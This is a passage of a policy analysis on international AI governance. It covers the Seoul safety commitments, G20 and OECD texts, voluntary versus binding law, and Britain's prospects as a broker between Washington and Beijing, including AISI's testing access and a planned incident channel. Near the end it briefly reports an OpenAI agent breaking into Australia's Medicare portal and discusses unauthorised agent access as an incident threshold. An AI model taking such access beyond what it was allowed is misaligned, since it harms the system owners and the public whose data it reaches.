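Finance ministers could also give the work to an experienced body. The Basel Committee, founded in 1974, had already written two sets of capital rules. The network of AI institutes has only just begun to write joint guidance, and China isn't a member. China was also outside the main financial committees until 2009, when the G20 brought it into the FSB and the Basel Committee. That gave Chinese officials a say in rules that Western central bankers had written without them. An invitation to the AI network might interest Beijing for the same reason,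 if Washington allowed it.

The FSB, which has both American and Chinese members, has published 12 recommended practices for financial firms that use AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that four cover company-wide management of AI and eight cover the control of risks throughout a system's use. Portfolio adds that the practices include setting thresholds at which an AI agent must ask for a person's approval. In July the FSB had advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but by October it had withdrawn this advice because agents do not reason like people.

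The practices are voluntary and don't cover the companies that build the models, but they show that a body created by the G20 can agree on a fairly specific text about AI and correct it within three months.

Banks also had strong commercial reasons to accept the rules. A Chinese or Brazilian bank that wants to open in London or New York needs a licence, which supervisors there can refuse if the bank's home country regulates banks badly. Investors charge more to lend to a bank with too little capital. Frontier developers also depend on foreign customers, which gives European regulators some power over them. But a Chinese company needs no licence to publish a model for the world to download, and American companies have little business in China to lose.

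The American government wanted a deal in 2008. Bush called the first summit and Obama supported the agreement in London, so the change of president did not interrupt the work. Trump's officials accept outside audits of AI companies at home, so Britain has some shared content to work with, but they have shown no desire for an international agreement.

Banking rules also have an advantage over some limits on AI, because a country that makes its banks hold more capital protects its own taxpayers even if other countries cheat. Capping its own developers' training compute protects a country much less, since a rival's model could still attack its hospitals. Incident reporting is closer to the bank capital rules, because a government learns about dangers at home whether or not other countries report theirs. The banking precedent therefore supports Burnham's principle of transparency more than it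 supports any attempt to slow development.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

In the framework, a company had to describe how it would test its models for severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments in Seoul appointed nobody to check them.

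Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such a framework before the summit. METR counted 12 in 2025, so nine more companies had published one after promising to. Eight of the 20 signatories had not. xAI, one of the 12, had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. The commitments therefore seem to have changed what companies published, although some of the nine might have written a framework anyway.

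The frameworks were often weak. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or at what level of capability it would pause development. SaferAI's standard may be too demanding for such a new field, but a promise to stop at a threshold means little if the company never specifies it.

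A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its own that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Even so, one careless competitor could give the others a reason to lower their standards.

An early dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to settle whether a company has broken a non-binding commitment. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had called the first release experimental, the commitments did not specify whether they covered experimental releases, and nobody had the authority to decide.

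Jennifer Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on what they had promised Joe Biden in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest, though other governments couldn't have known that either.

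### The OECD, G20 and Hiroshima texts

In May 2019 the members of the OECD and six other countries adopted broader principles that AI should benefit people, respect human rights, and be transparent, secure and accountable. In June the G20 endorsed a non-binding set drawn from them, so China and Russia accepted wording that a mostly Western organisation had written.

It is hard to say what difference the OECD's principles made. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* counted at least 60 countries that had adopted some kind of AI policy since 2017, and described efforts in Canada, Singapore, Japan and elsewhere to put general principles into practice. But Canada published the first national strategy two years before the OECD adopted its principles, and many of the other governments would probably have written policies without them. The clearest effect is on vocabulary. The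 European Union's legislators based their legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's, which makes it easier for a company to tell whether rules in different places apply to the same product.

Turobov and his colleagues analysed 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their discussions of AI governance (*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, 2025). Turobov thinks successive presidencies deliberately protected the subject from their other quarrels. The G20 kept its cooperative wording during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

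The finding is weak evidence about policy. Any member can block a G20 text, so a sentence about a race between Washington and Beijing would probably be cut during drafting. Governments also continued to compete while their diplomats wrote about cooperation. The United States blacklisted Huawei a month before the G20 endorsed the AI principles in 2019, and restricted China's access to advanced chips a month before the 2022 summit.

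Turobov concedes that technical collaboration may be limited, and that the documents leave ownership, profits and market power in AI largely unexamined. He argues that the shared language still limits what governments can later propose and gives them something to return to when relations improve. The claim that it limits later proposals looks doubtful after this year's Carolina Principles, in which the G20's ministers favoured avoiding new regulators. The claim that governments can return to it is more plausible, since Burnham can at least quote words that Trump's and Xi's governments both accepted in 2019.

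The G7 addresses developers more directly. In October 2023, through its Hiroshima Process, it published a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire about how these organisations apply the code, and it publishes their answers. By autumn 2025 about 20 organisations had responded, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

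The questionnaire lets readers compare companies on the same points. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty. Careful companies therefore do most of the reporting, and outsiders learn less about the companies that worry them most.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters of soft law see these texts as preparation for binding law. Governments and companies agree on terms, try out the procedures and find out who is lagging behind, and a legislature can then make the tested version compulsory. Critics fear that a voluntary promise removes the urgency to legislate, so the compulsory version never comes.

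California has provided good evidence for the supporters. In September 2025 it passed a law that applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation can cost them up to $1 million. The legislators noted in the law that leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

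The European Union went further. Its AI Act required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice on how to do this. Much of the code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments, with a written framework and risk levels that the company sets in advance. The chapter also generally calls for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and prove in some other way that it does. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, three years before Seoul, so the voluntary promises influenced the details but not the decision to legislate.

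Companies that keep voluntary commitments may also come to want a law, because it would bind competitors that don't keep them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that include risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

Criticism of voluntary commitments predates those made in Seoul. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Clara Maguire of the journalism non-profit The Citizens objected to giving technology companies a forum to report on their own voluntary promises. Carsten Jung, an economist at the think tank IPPR, compared the approach to the self-regulation of banks. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reports both criticisms.

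Experiments on environmental policy give the critics some support. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, found that voters, activists and government officials became less keen on strict laws after learning that companies had voluntarily agreed to modest limits. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. People may react differently to AI, which frightens many of them more than ordinary pollution does. But if the result carries over, a weak Manchester Compact would reduce pressure for laws more if every frontier developer endorsed it than if half of them rejected it.

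California's AI legislation supports both sides. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. The much weaker law he signed a year later contains neither requirement and mostly makes developers do what the Seoul signatories had already promised. The voluntary frameworks probably made that law easier to pass, but they may also have made it easier for legislators to require nothing more.

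The banking rules had two features that the Seoul commitments lacked. Countries had a date by which to put the standards into their own law, and an official body published a list of those that had done so. Britain could propose both for the Manchester Compact without turning it into a treaty. American governments accepted both for their banks, although the United States then missed the date.

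## Whether Britain can act as an honest broker

A deadline and a public list of laggards would help the Manchester Compact only if someone could persuade both the United States and China to accept them. Burnham has offered Britain as the mediator. Britain would need to give the two governments something they can't get by talking to each other directly, which they have done a good deal this year.

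### What brokers do

Political scientists usually call an honest broker's work mediation. Saadia Touval and William Zartman, in *International Mediation in Theory and Practice* (1985), distinguish three kinds, the simplest of which is carrying messages. In 1980, when the American and Iranian governments were not speaking, Algerian diplomats carried proposals between them until Iran agreed to release 52 American hostages.

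A mediator can also propose terms. At Camp David in 1978, Jimmy Carter's team wrote more than twenty drafts before Egypt and Israel accepted one. A powerful mediator can also change what the parties stand to gain or lose, as the United States did by giving both countries large amounts of aid after they made peace.

On technical subjects, a third party can also offer neutral expertise. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries proposed an international commission of scientists to assess for the nuclear powers whether suspicious tremors were nuclear tests. The proposal did not settle the argument over inspections, partly because Moscow and Washington interpreted it differently.

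### Whether a broker has to be neutral

The usual argument for a neutral mediator is that a government will reveal the least it would accept only to someone who won't pass it on to the other side. Touval and Zartman think leverage matters more. Mediators nearly always have interests of their own, and a government may accept a biased mediator who can get concessions from the side they favour. Egypt accepted the United States as a mediator, even though it was Israel's closest ally, because Egypt knew that nobody else was likely to persuade Israel to leave the Sinai peninsula.

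Andrew Kydd gives another reason in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003): bias can make advice believable. Suppose American negotiators can demand strict inspections, worth 8 to them if China agrees and nothing if it walks out. Or they can settle for looser ones, worth 5, which China would certainly accept. They think there is a 66% chance that China would accept strict inspections. Demanding them is therefore worth about 5.3 on average, more than the 5 from looser ones, so the negotiators demand them.

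British diplomats have also been talking to Beijing and know more than Washington does about the chance of a deal if Washington holds out. Seven times out of ten, what they hear raises that chance to 90%. Otherwise it lowers the chance to 10%, and Washington should settle. But if Britain wanted only an agreement, it would prefer a certain deal to a 90% chance of one. It would therefore advise Washington to settle in both cases, and Washington would learn nothing from the advice.

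If Britain instead shared Washington's aims, it would recommend settling only when the news was bad for Washington. Washington could then believe the recommendation, and the chance that the talks failed would fall, using invented numbers, from 34% to 7%. The example shows why a friendly mediator may be better than a neutral one at persuading a government to make concessions.

The same closeness gives Beijing less reason to trust Britain's advice. If Britain shared American aims, it would tell Chinese negotiators that Washington was about to walk out whether or not this was true, so Beijing could not rely on the warning. And if the two powers are in a stag hunt, each needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. Washington might believe a British promise about China, but Beijing would have much less reason to believe one about the United States.

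The statistical evidence comes mostly from wars. Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) found that biased mediators in civil wars were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with detailed guarantees, such as power-sharing. Governments and rebels are very different from two superpowers, so the finding only weakly supports using a biased broker on AI.

Kydd's argument would help Britain only if Britain knew something about China that Washington didn't and felt free to say so. Both conditions are doubtful. Britain shares much of its intelligence with the United States, and Trump can ask Xi directly.

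### Britain's assets and liabilities

Burnham's clearest asset as a mediator is the G20 chair, which lets British officials propose terms by writing the first draft. He can also offer the expertise of AISI, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

Britain also has contacts on both sides. Isabella Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, said Britain and China had previously had very close exchanges on technology, policy and cybersecurity, mitk.am reported. Gina Neff, who runs a technology centre at Cambridge University, thought building a bridge between China and the United States might be a way to bring the Americans in. She suggested that Burnham offer Washington a third party's safety evaluations while coordinating with allies.

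Beijing may have other reasons to welcome Burnham. Aled Lloyd Owen, of a non-profit that studies responsible AI, said Burnham's call for cooperation lets Xi show his differences with the Trump administration. If so, Chinese officials might praise the British proposal mainly because Washington dislikes it, which would make it harder for Trump to sign.

Britain has very little leverage. It can offer other governments AISI's help and a say in drafting the principles, but it cannot relax American chip controls or open Chinese laboratories to outsiders. It also relies on American companies for frontier models. Egypt accepted Carter as a mediator because he could influence Israel, and nothing suggests that Burnham can influence Trump in the same way.

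The new defence partnership will not help Britain win Beijing's trust as a broker. Burnham said it would protect Britain's critical national infrastructure but gave no further detail (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. If the partnership is partly a defence against such attacks, Britain would be helping the United States protect itself from China while mediating between them.

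Britain, like the United States, refused to sign in Paris, which supports the same conclusion. Its absence from the Norwegian-Finnish statement is more ambiguous, because it kept Britain uncommitted, which a mediator might want, but disappointed the countries most likely to support a British text. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the European Union would push Britain out if they could.

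### Washington's control over AISI's access

On 24 September, two days after Burnham's speech to the General Assembly, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

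The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, says that, according to the American official, Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable aim, since a model that can find flaws in American networks is dangerous whoever has it. Mint's English summary, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, quotes the official as calling the approach "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

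The last claim is hard to reconcile with what AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee earlier that month. He said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had cleared Astra first or they had not applied the policy to every model.

Anthropic seems to have complied with the White House's request. It did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and said it was working with the American government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The White House had only made a request, but ignoring it risked annoying the administration.

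OpenAI declined to comment on the report, and neither the White House nor Anthropic commented publicly. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so the story doesn't depend only on Politico's anonymous sources. The British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

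On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister said that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, which fits the Telegraph's account.

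AISI therefore appears to have regained its access on the same voluntary terms as before, but Washington could interrupt it again. By 20 November Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director, and the new director may take a different view.

Kydd's argument shows why a broker can be close to one side, but the problem in this episode is Britain's dependence on the United States. A close ally can bring Washington bad news because Washington believes it means well, but Britain has a reason to soften the news because the US government can take away AISI's most valuable access. Beijing could reasonably ask whether AISI would publish a very damaging result about an American model in the week before a new model was due.

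Hall called AISI Britain's strength and said that if it weakened, Britain's attempt to lead on AI safety would weaken too. Neff added that a voluntary system would be hard to defend to the British public if the leading companies stopped cooperating. A law requiring tests before a model is sold in Britain would make AISI's position more secure, though the companies could respond by selling their models there later.

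### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials began direct talks on AI before Trump's second term, meeting in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in writing, which makes it the clearest understanding they have reached on AI. It included no means of verification, and neither government had proposed letting AI make that decision.

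Trump and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had set it up.

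Xi then visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' texts of 25 and 26 September, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They differ mainly in Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

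The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said no major military operation should begin without a person. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control over AI in general. It does not mention military decisions.

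| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel, September | Both sides agreed to establish it | The same |
| Military AI, November | Humans always involved; no autonomous major operations | No mention in Global Times' report |
| AI in general, November | "Joint guardrails" to follow | More coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

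None of the written statements after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it is close to what he told Biden about nuclear weapons. But a Chinese official could later deny it without contradicting a signed text.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November. He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out. The announcement was still a notable change, since he had rejected guardrails in September. He had also told reporters then that America was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

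Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. In *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the Korea Times interpreted the American text as referring to the presidents' own meeting, and they did discuss AI in Shenzhen. None of these reports describes a separate meeting of officials or engineers. About a week before Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two governments were still establishing the incident channel and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). So there is good evidence of one working session, in September, and of a presidential conversation, but not yet of a channel in operation.

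### What a third party could still add

Algeria was useful as a mediator because the two governments would not speak to each other. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and may meet again in Miami, so they hardly need Burnham to carry messages. They could also settle the most sensitive questions more easily without eighteen other G20 members present.

China doesn't regard the bilateral talks as a replacement for wider ones. Its foreign ministry called them an "important pathway" for AI governance but insisted on a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules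 and standards". Wang's aim is close to Burnham's, but in his version China and the United States would develop the rules.

An agreement written only by the United States and China might leave out what other countries need. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government disclosed it only in September. Canberra would get no warning of a similar breach through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The other G20 members therefore have a strong interest in having any US-Chinese agreement on incidents extended to them, and a G20 chair is well placed to ask for this.

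The channel also needs much technical work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably meet it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

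These thresholds would produce very different numbers of warnings. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the attack on it would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning but reveal more about each side's experiments, so officials might be tempted to ignore it. A third party could propose a graded scale, with a brief notice for minor breaches and an immediate call for anything that threatened a hospital or a power grid.

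The United States has begun the domestic part. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but the detailed practices that American agencies published a week later were voluntary.

Direct talks could also break down over a trade dispute, because the first session was part of the trade consultations. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including Chinese companies' remote use of them, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

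Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, a mediator would gain little by pressing the two powers for more, but could help protect those results. Zartman's later work suggests that rivals turn to mediators when they are in a stalemate that hurts both. Washington and Beijing are not in that position over AI, but a serious incident during a trade dispute could put them there.

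### Other possible brokers

Several countries and the UN could offer similar services, and some have advantages that Britain lacks.

| Possible broker | Relations with Washington | Relations with Beijing | Expertise in testing | Own meeting in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Close but dependent | Working contacts; an American ally | Very strong | G20 |
| Norway | Close ally | Normal again since 2016 | Limited | None of this size |
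| Canada | Strained by tariffs | Recovering from a long dispute | Strong | None of this size |
| Singapore | Good | Good | Good | None of this size |
| Switzerland | Good, with trade disputes | Good | Limited | Geneva AI Summit |
| India | Uneven | Strained by a disputed border | Growing | None of this size |
| UN | Opposed to a UN role | Strongly in favour of one | A scientific panel | Global Dialogue |

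Norway has the best-known record as a broker. Its diplomats had hardly any power over Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization, but they hosted the secret talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accords between the two. But China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Norway has also become an advocate on AI, since its prime minister helped to write the September statement.

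Canada is even more clearly an advocate, since its minister is trying to organise coalitions. It has also suffered from being caught between the United States and China. In 2018 it arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request, and China then detained two Canadians for almost three years.

Singapore looks like the strongest candidate for quiet talks. It has good relations with Washington and Beijing, hosted Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018, and belongs to the international testing network. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Although it signed the September statement, it would face much less resistance in Beijing than a NATO member would. It isn't in the G20, so it could help prepare a deal but not put it to the group's leaders.

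Switzerland can offer a venue and a reputation for discretion. Geneva hosted American-Chinese talks on AI in 2024 and on trade in 2025. If Swiss and British officials divided the work, engineers could argue over definitions at the Geneva summit in June and leaders could endorse the result in Manchester.

India has a market of several hundred million AI users that American companies badly want, an advantage the others mostly lack. It also persuaded both powers to sign the New Delhi declaration, though the declaration was weak. But India disputes a long border with China.

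The UN is the only candidate broker that one of the parties, the United States, has rejected in advance. Its scientific panel could still provide neutral expertise. Washington's attitude might soften after a new secretary-general takes office in January 2027, but that is too uncertain to plan a 2027 agreement around.

No country that might act as broker has much leverage over both the United States and China. Britain's advantages over the other candidates are the G20 chair, which lasts only a year, and its AI Security Institute (AISI).

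### Mediator, coalition leader or supplier of standards

Burnham's phrase "honest broker" covers at least three different jobs, and Britain is not equally suited to them.

The evidence is weakest for Britain as a mediator between the two powers. Neither has asked for one. They have their own dialogue, Britain cannot reward or punish either, and Washington has shown that it can interrupt AISI's work. Macmillan helped start talks on a test ban, but Britain had nuclear weapons of its own to negotiate about. Under Kydd's model, Britain could still play a narrow role by telling Washington privately when a demand would drive China away. It could do this well only if its officials spent much more time in Beijing than Burnham's public statements suggest they do.

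Britain would be better equipped to lead a coalition than to act as a broker. Its autumn agreements with Canada and Norway cover testing, and it is coordinating the testing network this year. Chatham House argued in October that Britain should promote cooperation among middle powers and take a leading role on AI security. The British government was then considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, and other coalition members could copy it.

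But France and Canada have already started coalitions, and Britain would have trouble leading countries whose main statement it refuses to sign. Leading a coalition would also conflict with mediating, because a leader argues for the members' demands and a mediator has to tell them when a demand would prevent a deal. Britain would find it very hard to do both if its partners insisted on mandatory testing.

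The evidence is strongest for Britain as a supplier of technical standards. AISI has tested leading American and Chinese models, and American and British testers have worked together on one of them. Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to exchange testing practices, so there may be some demand for such standards. A standard also requires less trust than mediation, because a Chinese laboratory that doubts Britain's neutrality can still run a published test on its own model and see whether the method works.

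Another American request to withhold models would damage this role less than the others, because AISI could still develop methods on open models. But testers who have not seen the newest models may set thresholds for the dangers of older ones. China is outside the testing network, and its officials would probably object to standards they had no part in writing. AISI could show them early drafts and invite Chinese researchers to run the tests, as long as it published the same drafts for everyone.

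A definition of a reportable incident would be a good first offer from Britain. Washington and Beijing need one for their channel, and the other G20 members need one to decide which incidents they want to be told about. AISI could draft one without access to any company's unreleased model.
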